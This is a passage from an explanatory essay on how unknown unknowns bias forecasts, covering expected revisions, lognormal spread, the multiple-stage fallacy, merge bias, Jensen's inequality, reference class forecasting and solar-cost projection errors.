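Questions with a deadline almost always behave like this. Say that a volcano has a 10% chance of erupting in the next twelve months and is equally likely to erupt in any month if it hasn't done so already. After a month without an eruption, the chance that it will erupt before the deadline is 9.2%. In that first month, the forecast has a 99.1% chance of falling slightly and a 0.9% chance of jumping to 100%. A year of slowly falling forecasts doesn't show that the forecaster started too high. She knew at the start that her forecast would probably fall, but she would have been overconfident if she had cut it to 5% then.

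A forecaster should also expect her estimate to move towards the outcome she already thinks likely. If she gives an event an 80% chance and then learns whether it happened, her estimate has an 80% chance of rising by 20 percentage points and a 20% chance of falling by 80.

A run of revisions in one direction is thus weak evidence that a forecaster is biased, but her average revision across many unrelated questions is better evidence. If her probabilities rise by 5 points on average over several hundred questions, she is probably leaving something out and can start accounting for it. The questions have to be unrelated because a single breakthrough could raise every forecast about the same technology.

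### Known biases and impaired judgment

All this assumes that the forecaster's beliefs obey the rules of probability, but people's beliefs often don't. If a builder's last thirty jobs took on average 40% longer than he predicted, he has good reason to expect the next one to overrun. The symmetry argument shows that he should add the 40% now if he knows about the bias, not that his estimate is already unbiased. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith made a similar point about AI risk in 2023, arguing that people who expect to become more worried later should be more worried already.

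Other people can also predict the builder's revisions without anyone's beliefs being incoherent. A colleague who has seen the soil survey may know that the builder will soon raise his estimate, even though the builder doesn't know it himself.

Sometimes a person should not adopt the view she expects to hold later. Maher describes someone who is sure that she can't drive safely after ten drinks, and also sure that after ten drinks she would think she could. That prediction shouldn't make her more confident now. Van Fraassen (1995) reports that his critics mostly relied on cases like that of Ulysses, who foresaw that the sirens would disrupt his judgment. Similarly, a forecaster who expects to get carried away at the next product launch has no reason to change her estimate today. She should be guided by the view she expects to hold later only if she also expects to know more by then and to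 reason at least as well as she does now.

A more technical exception concerns people who may be unsure what their evidence is. *Updating for Externalists* discusses the philosopher Bernhard Salow's result that such people could use the standard updating rule to delude themselves, by designing experiments guaranteed to raise their confidence in a claim whether or not it is true. The paper treats this as a reason to replace the rule, since such experiments are clearly not rational inquiry.

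### Four senses of direction

When someone says that omitted factors push a forecast later, she may mean any of four things:

- The mean moves later.
- The median moves later.
- The tail of late dates gets longer, so that very late arrival becomes more likely or would come even later.
- The chance of arrival before some threshold, such as 2030, goes down.

Whether an omitted factor makes an event earlier or later can depend on which statistic is used. Suppose everyone expects a project to take exactly 10 years, but an unnoticed factor has an 80% chance of shortening it to 8 years and a 20% chance of stretching it to 30. Taking the factor into account lowers the median from 10 years to 8 but raises the mean from 10 years to 12.4. The chance of finishing within 9 years rises from zero to 80%, and the chance of taking more than 20 years rises from zero to 20%.

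The senses can give different answers even when a forecaster only becomes less certain and has no view about whether blockers or accelerants are more likely. For example, suppose the time until a technology arrives has a lognormal distribution, which means that the logarithm of the time is normally distributed. This distribution suits quantities that can't be negative and whose errors tend to multiply, so that arriving in less than half the median time is as likely as taking more than twice as long. The parameter sigma controls its spread. With a median of 10 years and a sigma of 0.5, about two-thirds of the probability lies between 6 and 16 years. With a sigma of 1.0, that range widens to between about 4 and 27 years.

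| | Sigma 0.5 | Sigma 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 10 years | 10 years |
| Mean | 11.3 years | 16.5 years |
| Most likely time (the peak of the curve) | 7.8 years | 3.7 years |
| Earliest 10% of outcomes | before 5.3 years | before 2.8 years |
| Latest 10% of outcomes | after 19 years | after 36 years |
| Chance of arrival within 5 years | 8% | 24% |
| Chance of arrival within 20 years | 92% | 76% |

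The added spread in the second column could be used to argue that humility means expecting the technology later, or that it means expecting it sooner, without naming a blocker or an accelerant. The mean is about five years later, and the chance that the technology still won't exist after 20 years has tripled, from 8% to 24%. But the chance of arrival within 5 years has also tripled, and the most likely time has moved about four years earlier. In a 2023 dispute over AI dates, one participant associated unknown unknowns mainly with delay, while another thought they should make both early and late dates more likely.

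The changes in the last two rows follow a general rule. If a forecaster widens a distribution around a fixed median, the chance of passing any threshold moves towards 50%. For the lognormal, the chance of arrival within t years is

Φ(ln(t / median) / sigma)

where Φ gives the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below a number. For 5 years, ln(5/10) is −0.69. Dividing by a sigma of 0.5 gives −1.39, and dividing by 1.0 gives −0.69. The second result is closer to zero, where Φ equals 50%. A larger sigma always has this effect, so chances below 50% rise and chances above 50% fall.

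The relative change is greatest for thresholds far from the median. The chance of arrival within 2 years rises from 0.06% to 5.4%, which is more than 80 times as high. The width of the distribution can therefore matter more than the median to someone who has to prepare for very early arrival.

The rule assumes that the forecaster keeps the median fixed as she adds uncertainty. If she raises sigma to 1.0 but keeps the mean at 11.3 years instead, the median falls to 6.9 years and the chance of arrival within 10 years rises from 50% to 65%. The effect of adding uncertainty therefore depends on what she holds constant, and she needs a reason to choose the median over the mean. One possible reason is that she thinks her original estimate was as likely to be too early as too late.

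The symmetry argument applies to the mean and to the chance of passing any threshold, because both are expected values, but it doesn't apply to the median. If the analyst with a sigma of 1.0 is about to learn the exact arrival date, her new median will be that date, which is equally likely to be before or after the 10-year mark. But the dates after the mark can be much further from it, so the average of her possible new medians is 16.5 years. She therefore expects her median to rise by 6.5 years on average, even though 10 years is the correct median to give now. AI forecasters usually quote medians, and these could move to later dates on average over many questions even if the forecasters had made no mistake.

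### Whether unawareness breaks the argument

A critic can object that to use the law of iterated expectations, a forecaster has to list what she might learn so that she can average over everything she might believe tomorrow, and by definition she can't list unknown unknowns.

A formal result in economics supports this objection. Standard models of decision-making describe uncertainty with a fixed set of possible states of the world. *How is non-knowledge represented in economic theory?* (2012) reports a theorem that Eddie Dekel, Barton Lipman and Aldo Rustichini proved in 1998 from three axioms about unawareness. If the person in the model knows everything that is true in all states, she is never unaware of anything. If she knows whatever follows from what she knows, being unaware of even one thing means that she knows nothing. Neither case describes real forecasters, who know many things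 and are unaware of many others. Later work has changed the models in response. For instance, *Unforeseen Evidence* (2019) generalizes Bayesian updating so that a person's later beliefs can cover more possibilities than her earlier ones.

The obvious fix is to add a catch-all to the list, but many philosophers doubt that anyone can rationally give it a probability. De Canson collects their objections in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*. Wesley Salmon called the probability of the catch-all utterly intractable, and Richard Bradley asked on what basis we could choose one when we know nothing about the possibilities it contains. De Canson thinks the objection fails. Her example is a person who has never heard of short stories and wonders whether a wrapped book she has received is a novel or a collection of poems. On de Canson's view, learning about short stories lets this person distinguish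 a possibility that was already within "neither a novel nor poems", rather than add one from outside her old list.

Steele and Stefánsson, in *Beyond Uncertainty*, answer the objection more directly. They point out that a forecaster can predict how new possibilities might change her beliefs about the old ones without knowing what the new possibilities are. In their example, someone gives sunny weather 40%, cloudy weather 40% and some other weather 20%. She expects to think of what the other weather might be, and believes that this will leave her at either 60% sunny and 20% cloudy or 20% sunny and 60% cloudy, with equal probability. Her expected probability is therefore 40% for sunny and 40% for cloudy, the same as her current ones. Steele and Stefánsson's Awareness Reflection principle requires current and expected beliefs to match in this way.

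They defend it with a Dutch book, a set of bets that a person considers fair one by one but that together guarantee her a loss. To see how it works, suppose she thinks there is an even chance that greater awareness will leave her 30% confident of sun. On the assumption that this happens, however, she is now 40% confident of sun, which breaks the rule. A bookmaker sells her three tickets at prices she considers fair:

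| Ticket | Price |
|---|---|
| Pays $100 if she ends up at 30% and it is sunny | $20 |
| Pays $40 if she does not end up at 30% | $20 |
| Pays $10 if she ends up at 30% | $5 |

She has paid $45. If she doesn't end up at 30%, she collects $40 and loses $5. If she does, she collects $10, and the bookmaker then offers her $30 for a promise to pay him $100 if it is sunny. She accepts, because $30 is a fair price at 30% confidence. The promise cancels out the first ticket whatever the weather, so she has again collected $40 and lost $5. The bookmaker never has to describe the new kind of weather.

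For this reply to work, Steele and Stefánsson require that the forecaster can list the credences she might end up with, give each a probability, and expect nothing to interfere with her reasoning along the way. Many forecasters couldn't produce such a list for a question about AI in 2040. The principle also covers only what she expects now, not how her beliefs should change once a new possibility appears, which is a separate dispute.

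Even so, the objection doesn't support claiming a direction. Someone who says unknown unknowns will make a technology arrive later has an expectation about their effect, and she can include it in her forecast. If she has no expectation, the symmetry argument doesn't apply to her, but she also has no grounds for saying "later".

A forecaster also doesn't need precise probabilities to claim a direction. Suppose she starts from Halstead's 70% again and can narrow w, the chance that something unlisted matters, only to between 10% and 40%. If q, the chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 in that case, could be anything from 10% to 90%, her adjusted forecast could be anywhere from 46% to 78%, and she can't say whether omitted factors raise or lower it. But if she has evidence that q is at most 60%, the range becomes 46% to 69%. She still doesn't know how large the adjustment should be, but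 she knows it should be downwards. Evidence about q can come from the structure of the forecast or from the record of past errors.

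## Directions that follow from the structure of a forecast

A forecaster can sometimes tell which way an omitted factor would push her estimate without knowing what the factor is. If she lists the things that must go right before a product can launch, any requirement she forgot can only make the launch less likely. Similar rules exist for schedules, quantities that respond unevenly to shocks, and lists of arguments. Each rule depends on conditions that often fail in practice.

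### Required steps and alternative routes

Suppose a launch needs five steps, each with a 90% chance of success if the earlier ones succeeded. The chance of a launch is then 0.9⁵, or 59%. If it also needs two steps that the forecaster didn't list, each with the same 90% chance, the figure should be 0.9⁷, or 48%.

Now suppose an accident can happen by any of five independent routes, each with a 10% chance. The chance that none of them causes an accident is 0.9⁵, or 59%, so the chance of an accident is 41%. Two more independent routes that the forecast didn't list, also at 10% each, would raise it to 52%.

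An unlisted step multiplies the result by a number no greater than 1, whatever the step is. An unlisted route can only reduce the chance that every route fails. The forecaster therefore knows which way each omission skews the result, but not by how much. This is consistent with the symmetry argument, because the 59% and 41% are only the probabilities her lists imply.

She can't tell the direction of her error if she has omitted both factors that raise the chance and factors that lower it. Suppose the launch really needs seven steps, but she also left out a fallback that has a 25% chance of rescuing the launch if any step fails. The chance is then 48% + 52% × 25%, or 61%, slightly more than the original 59%. The same problem arises with routes to the accident. If there is a 30% chance that one unlisted safeguard blocks all seven routes, the 52% falls to 37%, below the 41% from the original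 list. A new route also adds nothing to the chance if it leads to the accident only when a listed one does.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

When a forecaster lists the steps an outcome requires and multiplies their probabilities, any steps missing from the list should make the result too high. But Yudkowsky (2017) argues in *Hero Licensing* that the result is usually too low in practice, and he calls this error the multiple-stage fallacy.

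Yudkowsky's example is an imaginary conversation, set in 2010, about whether his Harry Potter fan fiction will become the most reviewed story of its kind. He puts the chance of success on roughly that scale at 10%. A critic takes the factors Yudkowsky considers important and gives him an 80% chance of staying enthusiastic, 50% of writing fast enough, 25% of producing a story as good as the one in his head, and 50% of learning quickly enough on the way. Multiplying these gives 5%, and the critic hasn't yet allowed for how readers will react.

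Yudkowsky objects that the factors are correlated. A writer who stays enthusiastic is more likely to write fast and keep learning, so the later probabilities should be higher than they would be on their own. Raising both 50% figures to 70% would be enough to raise the product to his 10%.

He also argues that people give middling probabilities to almost anything they are asked about. Car mechanics, for example, assign more total probability to a dead battery, alternator problems and spark plugs when asked about each separately than to "electrical system failures" as a whole. When a forecast multiplies the probabilities of many steps, middling numbers guarantee a low answer. Ten steps at 80% each give 11%, and the steps would have to average about 93% to give an even chance.

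Finally, he says that the outcome rarely depends on every item on the list. He could have won an audience with the early chapters, lost his writing speed, and still had a large impact. People also try harder or fix things when a step goes wrong.

Yudkowsky doubts that careful wording solves the first problem, because someone who asks for "the probability given that the earlier steps succeeded" will probably write down the same numbers. In an earlier post he used the example of Donald Trump's campaign for the 2016 Republican nomination, which the statistician Nate Silver had divided into six stages. If each stage had a probability of 50%, Trump's chance of passing all six would be less than 2%. But a forecaster who had watched Trump pass the early stages would have concluded that her view of the race was wrong. If her probabilities for the six stages therefore rose from 50% to 60%, 70%, 80%,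 90% and 95%, the product would be 14%.

Yudkowsky says his own story became the most reviewed Harry Potter fan fiction. This is weak support for his argument, because he wrote most of the dialogue in 2014, when he already knew the result. To show that multiplying the probabilities of each step usually gives too low an estimate, he would need a large set of step-by-step forecasts and their outcomes.

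His earlier post also criticized an estimate of the chance that cryonics would work, meaning that people frozen after death could one day be revived. The blogger who made the estimate, jefftk, replied in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016) that all his probabilities were conditional on nothing earlier having gone wrong. For instance, he thought it unlikely that simulating a preserved brain would be too expensive, because any world that got that far would probably have very cheap computers. He had also looked for alternative routes to revival and found none that mattered. He put the chance of physical revival without simulation, for example, below 0.1%. But he conceded that it is hard to imagine a surprising success as vividly as one would experience it, and that this is a reason to take such predictions less seriously. He also admitted that his first version had so many categories labelled "other"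 that they added up to a 75% chance of failure, which shows how a forecaster can count unknown unknowns several times.

More generally, jefftk argues that listing the steps makes people think them through and protects them from the planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate how long their own projects will take. He adds that businesses successfully use the method to estimate what share of people will complete a series of steps, such as those leading to a purchase. This success is a good argument for the arithmetic but a weaker one for guesses about unique events. Businesses can often calculate conditional frequencies by counting how many people who reached one step went on to the next, but nobody has such counts for reviving the dead.

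There is also evidence of an error in the other direction. In a 1974 text quoted by the decision-making website Farnam Street, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman reported that people tend to overestimate the chance that several things will all happen and underestimate the chance that at least one of them will. They start from the probability of a single event and don't adjust it enough. Someone told that each of seven steps has a 90% chance of success may therefore guess that the whole plan has a 75% chance, when the answer is 48%.

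Kahneman and Yudkowsky could both be right, because they describe different tasks. A person who guesses the whole answer at once tends to neglect how quickly small risks add up, while a person who assigns a number to every step may make each number too low. A forecaster can do both and treat a large gap between the answers as a reason to re-examine the list of steps. But she can't assume that the product must be too high because she has probably missed a step. Nor can she assume that an estimate that combines separate routes to an event must be too low because she has probably missed a route. If she lists 20 independent routes and gives each a modest 10%, she will already conclude that the event has an 88% chance.

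### Waiting for the last or the first

Dates have a similar structure. Suppose two independent tasks run in parallel, and each is equally likely to take 8 or 12 weeks, for an average of 10. A project that needs both tasks finishes in 8 weeks only if both are quick, which has a 1 in 4 chance. Otherwise it takes 12 weeks, so the average is (8 + 12 + 12 + 12) / 4, or 11 weeks. If two teams with the same odds instead race to one result, the race lasts 12 weeks only if both are slow, and the average is 9 weeks.

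| Number of tasks or teams | Average time until the last finishes | Average time until the first finishes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 weeks | 10 weeks |
| 2 | 11 weeks | 9 weeks |
| 3 | 11.5 weeks | 8.5 weeks |
| 5 | 11.9 weeks | 8.1 weeks |

An unlisted task can only delay a project that has to wait for everything, and an unlisted competitor can only bring forward the end of a race. A planner can underestimate a project's length even with a complete list of tasks. If two tasks run at the same time and take an average of 10 weeks each, and she concludes that the project will take 10 weeks, her estimate will be a week too short on average.

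Schedulers call this effect merge bias, because it arises where parallel paths in a plan merge. *Merge Bias and Schedule Underestimation*, part of the US Government Accountability Office's scheduling guidance, gives an example in which two lines of testing each have a 60% chance of finishing on time, so the milestone that needs both has a 36% chance. A third line at 60% reduces this to 22%. The guidance also describes a US Coast Guard cutter whose builders were most worried about a delivery milestone with 57 converging predecessors. If 57 independent paths each had a 99% chance of being on time, the milestone would have only a 56% chance. The schedule had 3,920 remaining activities, and a programme review two months earlier had identified a single risk.

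The Program Evaluation and Review Technique (PERT), a planning method from the 1950s, misses merge bias because it calculates the average length of each path and takes the longest as the length of the project. MacCrimmon and Ryavec (1964) investigated the size and direction of the resulting errors in *An Analytical Study of the PERT Assumptions*. In an example from *Project schedule risk analysis*, where three parallel paths merge, PERT predicts 21 days but the project takes 24 on average. According to *Bias in Pert Project Completion Time Calculations for a Real Network*, the error is largest when the paths have similar average lengths and very uncertain durations. The paper describes a real project whose manager would have thought his chances of finishing on time were very good when they were very poor.

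The effect disappears if the tasks' durations rise and fall together. If bad weather makes both tasks take 12 weeks and good weather makes both take 8, both finish at the same time, after 10 weeks on average. The effect also disappears if the schedule has enough slack. An unlisted task that takes between 2 and 6 weeks won't delay a project that is already waiting at least 8 weeks for something else. Managers can reduce the delay by moving staff to whichever task is running late. In a race, each entrant must be able to win alone. If two laboratories are each working on half of a machine, the buyer has to wait for the slower one.

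### Curved responses

Surprises can have a direction even when they are equally likely to raise or lower an input. Suppose a team has 100 units of work left and the forecaster expects it to complete 10 units a year, which gives 10 years. If factors she hasn't identified make the pace equally likely to be 5 or 15 units a year, the average pace is still 10. But the work will take either 20 years or 6.7 years, an average of 13.3 years.

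This is an example of Jensen's inequality. If a graph of the output against the input curves upwards, like a bowl, the average output is at least as high as the output at the average input. If the graph curves downwards, the average output is at most as high, and if it is a straight line, the two are equal. The graph of completion time against pace curves upwards, so uncertainty about the pace makes the average completion date later. The amount of work the team will complete in 10 years is 10 times the pace, so the same uncertainty leaves its average at 100 units.

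Taleb and Douady (2012), in *Mathematical Definition, Mapping, and Detection of (Anti)Fragility*, claim that this kind of reasoning can detect fragility even when the probabilities of shocks are unknown. They compare it to measuring a child with a faulty ruler, which gives the wrong height but can still show whether the child is growing.

One of their examples is a government budget that responds unevenly to unemployment. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the deficit would be $80 billion at 5% unemployment, $100 billion at 6% and $140 billion at 7%. The average of the deficits at 5% and 7% is $110 billion, which is $10 billion more than the deficit at 6%. Anything that makes 6% less likely, and 5% and 7% more likely by equal amounts, therefore raises the expected deficit, whether the cause is a banking crisis or something nobody has imagined.

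Taleb and Douady argue that for objects that have survived for a while, harm usually grows faster than force. A coffee cup receives thousands of small knocks. If harm were proportional to force, those knocks would have broken it long ago, so one large blow must do more damage than many small ones of the same total force. They make the same point about earthquakes, noting that close to 8,000 tremors below magnitude 2 occur every day and do no harm.

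Their definition of fragility uses only the worst outcomes. They choose a threshold for a very bad result and add up the losses beyond it, weighting each by its probability. Fragility is how fast this total grows as the spread on the bad side of the distribution increases. For example, if outcomes follow a normal distribution and the threshold is three standard deviations below the mean, a 20% wider spread makes the total almost five times as large.

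They then prove when a response f makes something more fragile than the source of stress that acts on it. The condition is

∫ H(x) f″(x) dx < 0

where the integral covers the bad side of the distribution. The second derivative f″(x) measures how the response curves at each level of stress x, and is negative where it curves downwards. H(x) is a weight, which for thresholds far enough out is positive in the tail and negative near the centre. (For a normal distribution, "far enough" means at least about 1.6 standard deviations.)

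The weight H depends on the distribution of shocks, so the test relies on probabilities more than Taleb and Douady suggest. If the response curves downwards in the tail and is roughly straight elsewhere, the integral is negative and the exact weights hardly matter. If the response also curves strongly near the centre, the two regions can have opposite effects on the integral, and the forecaster then needs to know the distribution to work out the sign.

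She also has to know how the response curves at levels of stress that nobody has observed. A wind turbine's output rises with roughly the cube of wind speed at low speeds. If the wind is equally likely to be 6 or 10 metres per second, the turbine produces about 19% more on average than in a steady wind of 8. Someone with data only up to 10 metres per second could conclude that variable wind is good for output, because the data don't show that a typical turbine's output stops rising a little above that speed, or that the turbine shuts down at around 25 metres per second. Unprecedented shocks are the most likely to push a system outside its observed range, so the method is least reliable for the shocks forecasters most want to use it on.

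The rule also assumes that a surprise acts through the input the forecaster is studying and doesn't change that input's average. But a new law, for example, could raise the deficit without affecting employment. Taleb and Douady also acknowledge that errors in a model can shift the average as well as the spread, and a favourable shift may outweigh the effect of the curve.

### Who made the list

Someone who looks harder for arguments on one side will miss more of them on the other. Suppose a question has 10 arguments for "yes" and 10 equally strong ones for "no", and a supporter of "yes" finds 8 of the first group but only 3 of the second. She has missed 2 arguments for "yes" and 7 for "no".

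But the missing arguments can favour the same side as the listed ones. If there had been 18 arguments for "yes" and only 2 for "no", the same search would on average have found about 14 for and fewer than 1 against. It would have missed about 4 for and 1 against, so most of the missing arguments would still support "yes", though by a smaller majority than the listed ones. A reader who knows that the search was one-sided should therefore expect the missing arguments to be less favourable to that side than the listed ones. She also needs some idea of how many arguments each side has in total before she can say that the missing ones favour the other side.

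This kind of selection can affect a list of steps too. Yudkowsky warned that a motivated sceptic would be tempted to keep adding stages. jefftk replied that he had wanted cryonics to work, and that before he built his model he had decided what probability would persuade him to sign up. That makes deliberate selection less likely, although he could still have found some kinds of failure easier to think of than others.

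People who make plans often hope the plans will succeed. In *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (2014), published by the charity evaluator GiveWell, co-founder Holden Karnofsky argues that missing factors will usually make an unusual plan look better than it is. He contrasts two ways of deciding. Sequence thinking means building one model, making a best guess at every number in it and accepting the result. Cluster thinking means considering several perspectives, such as a cost calculation, expert opinion and the record of similar projects, and limiting the influence of any that depend on shaky assumptions.

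Karnofsky expects that correcting for missing factors will more often move people towards ordinary behaviour than away from it, which he calls "regression to normality". He argues that an unconventional plan usually works only if many claims are all true, so a planner who overlooks one will overestimate the plan's chance of success. He also thinks that expert opinion often predicts "which way the arguments I haven't thought of yet will point". This is plausible when the experts have already considered those arguments. If most people who have studied a question for years disagree with a newcomer, she has probably missed something that supports their view.

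A forecaster can know the direction of an adjustment and still make it too small. In the GiveWell post's example, a donor compares a charity that vaccinates children with one that researches space colonization. She reduces her estimate for the second charity by 95% because the calculation is speculative, by 75% for doubts about the organization, by 80% because experts prefer the first charity, and by another 95% for the weaker record of similar charities. Together these cuts leave 1/8,000 of the original estimate, yet the space charity still comes out ahead because its imagined benefits are so large. Karnofsky would instead limit how much such an uncertain calculation can affect the decision, whatever its result.

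He defends cluster thinking as a way to make better decisions, not to reach correct beliefs, so it doesn't follow that a forecaster should move every surprising probability towards the conventional one. He supports his claims mainly with experience and plausible examples. He also lists ideas that he first resisted and later accepted, including the importance of global catastrophic risks, and says that most people defer to what is normal far too much.

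The adjustment fails when people hold the conventional view without having considered the question. If nobody has examined a new technology, the fact that most people ignore it is weak evidence about the arguments they would find if they looked. Expert opinion can also be one-sided if people enter a field because they already accept its main conclusion. The experts will then have collected many arguments for their view, and the missing ones may favour the outsiders.

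### One outcome described two ways

A launch that needs five steps can fail at any of them. A 59% chance of success is the same forecast as a 41% chance of failure, and adding two steps changes these chances to 48% and 52%. The direction of the change is the same whether we count steps to success or ways to fail, because every required step is also a possible way to fail.

The estimated direction of unknown unknowns can depend on how people break an outcome down. Carlsmith's estimate of the risk from AI multiplies the probabilities of six steps that lead to catastrophe, so an overlooked step would lower the risk. Others compare building safe AI to launching a rocket, where an overlooked requirement for safety would raise it. To find out which description fits, a forecaster can check whether the outcome could still happen without each item. If it couldn't, the item is a required step. If other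 items could produce the outcome instead, the item belongs to one of several routes.

Omissions often push a forecast in both directions. Suppose three companies are independently developing a vaccine, and each has to pass five stages with a 90% chance at each. Each company has a 59% chance of succeeding, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 93%. If every company also faces two stages that the forecaster didn't list, this falls to 86%. If there is also a fourth company that she didn't know about, facing the same seven stages, it returns to 93%. She would have expected omissions to make a vaccine less likely if she had studied one company closely, and more likely if she had only counted companies. To estimate the net effect, she needs to know how many stages and how many companies such forecasts usually miss.

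## Directions found in past forecasting errors

When a forecast leaves out some factors that would raise the outcome and others that would lower it, past errors can show which effect is usually larger. Planners of large projects mostly underestimate costs, while energy modellers overestimated the cost of solar power for years. Because the planners were too optimistic and the modellers too pessimistic, the two records don't support a general rule about the direction of surprises. To apply either record to a new forecast, a forecaster has to know what caused the errors, and several of the causes are unrelated to unknown unknowns.

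### Large projects

*Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects* (Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl, 2002) compared estimated and actual costs for 258 roads, railways, bridges and tunnels in 20 countries, finished between 1927 and 1998. It adjusted for inflation and used the estimate available at the time of the decision to build. Actual costs were higher than the estimate in 86% of projects. The average overrun was 28% overall, 45% for rail, 34% for bridges and tunnels, and 20% for roads. The study found no sign that estimates had improved in 70 years.

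Promoters object that this comparison is unfair because projects change. For example, a light-rail line in Los Angeles gained safer crossings and better pavements after its approval. But anyone predicting the final cost has to allow for changes of plan. The sample includes only projects with usable records, so it isn't random. Flyvbjerg and his co-authors think this makes the overruns look too small, because managers of the worst projects have reason to keep their figures private.

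Bent Flyvbjerg's group has since built a much larger database. Flyvbjerg, Budzier and Christodoulou (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Modular Natives*, report on 11,011 projects of 23 types, including these:

| Project type | Number of projects | Average overrun | Share that overran by more than 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar power | 41 | 1% | 2% |
| Roads | 2,086 | 15% | 10% |
| Rail | 372 | 39% | 27% |
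| IT | 5,360 | 73% | 18% |
| Nuclear power | 196 | 120% | 55% |
| Olympic Games | 21 | 157% | 76% |
| Nuclear waste storage | 25 | 233% | 52% |

Across the database, the average overrun is about 52%, but only 5,596 projects, or 51%, cost more than their estimates. Nearly half the projects are IT projects, and overruns may be more common among the others. But the share among the others can't be as high as the 86% in the 2002 study, because about 979 IT projects overran by more than half, which leaves at most 4,617 overruns among the 5,651 other projects, or 82%.

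*The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* (2022) reports that the most common overrun in a sample of 4,677 IT projects was around zero, but the average project cost 1.8 times its estimate. The largest overrun came from a small piece of workflow software that was budgeted at $1,500 and cost $425,000, about 283 times as much. That project alone accounts for 6 of the 80 percentage points in the average overrun. A forecast of an IT project's expected cost should therefore be well above the estimate, even though the single most likely cost is close to it.

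With tails like this, the direction of the average error can be clear while its size remains very uncertain. *The Oxford Olympics Study 2024* (2024) found that every Games in its data went over budget. *Regression to the Tail* (2020) gives estimates of the true average cost that range from 2.7 to 8.5 times the budget, depending on the curve fitted to the same Games. The higher estimate comes from a curve that makes extreme overruns much more likely than the short record suggests.

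### Students' theses

In *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994) studied people who had little to gain from a low estimate. They telephoned 37 psychology students finishing their theses and asked each for three predictions of when they would submit their thesis.

| Prediction | Average | Students who finished in time |
|---|---|---|
| If everything went as well as possible | 27.4 days | 4 of 37 |
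| Best estimate | 33.9 days | 11 of 37 |
| If everything went as badly as possible | 48.6 days | 18 of 37 |

The students took 55.5 days on average. This figure excludes four who still hadn't finished two semesters later, so the true average is higher. More than half took longer than their own worst case. Their predictions were still informative, because students who expected to take longer than others usually did. Someone who knew about the bias could have corrected for it by multiplying each best estimate by about 1.6.

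In a later experiment in the same series, Buehler and colleagues told some students to connect their past experience with the new prediction, and these students' estimates were no longer too optimistic. In another experiment, observers predicted when those students would finish and overestimated the time. The direction of the error on the same tasks therefore depended on who made the forecast.

### Reference class forecasting

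Reference class forecasting uses past errors to correct a new estimate. It grew out of work by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who called judging a case by its similarity to past ones the "outside view". *Reference Class Forecasting for Hong Kong's Major Roadworks Projects* (2017) describes three steps:

1. Find a group of similar projects that have finished.
2. Work out how far their actual results differed from their estimates.
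3. Compare the new project with this group to predict its most likely outcome.

Suppose a city expects a new subway to cost $1 billion. The planners find ten earlier subways and divide each one's actual cost by its estimate. The ratios, invented for this example, are 0.95, 1.05, 1.15, 1.25, 1.35, 1.45, 1.55, 1.70, 1.90 and 2.65. The median is 1.40, so a budget of $1.4 billion has about an even chance of covering the cost. Only two of the ten exceeded 1.70, so $1.7 billion has about an 80% chance. The mean is 1.50, which makes the expected cost $1.5 billion. *Survival of the Unfittest* (2013) reports that promoters of real rail projects would have to add 40% to a typical estimate for an even chance of staying within budget.

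Planners can do this without identifying what might go wrong. Flyvbjerg and colleagues argued in 2002 that nobody can say exactly which geological or safety problems a project will meet, but that experience shows how likely it is that some such problem will raise the cost.

Judgment can bring the bias back in the third step, because most planners can think of reasons why their project is an exception. The method assumes that the new project will do no better or worse than the old ones, and the Hong Kong paper warns against changing the result without strong evidence to the contrary.

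Batselier and Vanhoucke (2016), in *Practical Application and Empirical Evaluation of Reference Class Forecasting for Project Management*, tested reference class forecasting on data from real projects. It predicted both cost and time more accurately than Monte Carlo simulation, which combines many random draws for the uncertain parts of a plan, and earned value management, which predicts the final result from progress and spending so far. Flyvbjerg and Bester (2021), in *The Cost-Benefit Fallacy*, list several other independent evaluations that support the method. This is good evidence for projects with close precedents, but it can't show how well the method works when there are none. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) recommends the method but acknowledges that it may fail to predict outcomes more extreme than any in the record.

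### Solar and nuclear power

Forecasts of technology costs have sometimes erred in the opposite direction. In *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (2022), Way, Ives and colleagues looked at 2,905 projections of how fast the cost of solar power systems would fall between 2010 and 2020. The average projected fall was 2.6% a year, and every projection was below 6%. Costs fell by 15% a year. Over ten years, that amounts to a fall of 80%, compared with 23% at the average projected rate.

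The 2,905 projections are much weaker evidence than 2,905 independent ones would be, because they came from only nine modelling teams. The teams also called them projections rather than forecasts, meaning that they worked out what would follow from certain assumptions without claiming that those assumptions were true. But even in scenarios with strong climate policy and rapid innovation, projected solar costs stayed well above their historical trend.

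Many of these models included Wright's law, which holds that a technology's cost falls by a fixed percentage each time its cumulative production doubles. At the 20% that Flyvbjerg and colleagues give for solar panels in their 2026 paper, the cost after n doublings is:

starting cost × 0.8ⁿ

Seven doublings reduce the cost by 79%. Without constraints, a model with this rule may switch to solar power implausibly fast, so modellers added limits on how quickly people could install it and "floor costs" below which its cost could never fall. These limits can only lower the forecast growth of solar power or raise its forecast cost. Actual costs have already fallen below several of the floors.

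Way and colleagues prefer to use Wright's law without cost floors and to base error bars on how irregular a technology's past progress has been. Researchers tested this approach on about 6,000 forecasts for 50 technologies, fitting each trend only to data from before the forecast date. The errors were about as large as the method predicted. The tests took later production as given, so they show that the method can predict costs if future production is known. Way and colleagues point out that costs can be predictable even when nobody can predict which innovations will lower them.

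Solar power's falling costs are unusual. Way and colleagues report that the inflation-adjusted costs of most technologies have stayed roughly flat. Carbon capture and storage, which traps carbon dioxide and keeps it underground, has got no cheaper in 50 years of commercial use. A forecaster who draws lessons only from solar power is relying on an example chosen after its success was known.

Optimism about a technology can be badly wrong, as it was for nuclear power. In the 1970s nuclear power was growing about as fast as solar power, wind power and batteries have grown in recent decades. Anyone who extrapolated that growth would have expected far more nuclear power than the world now has. Instead, it soon levelled off, and its costs rose rather than fell. *The Oxford Olympics Study 2024* found that only 3% of 196 nuclear plants came in on or under budget, compared with 61% of 41 solar projects.

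### The hiding hand

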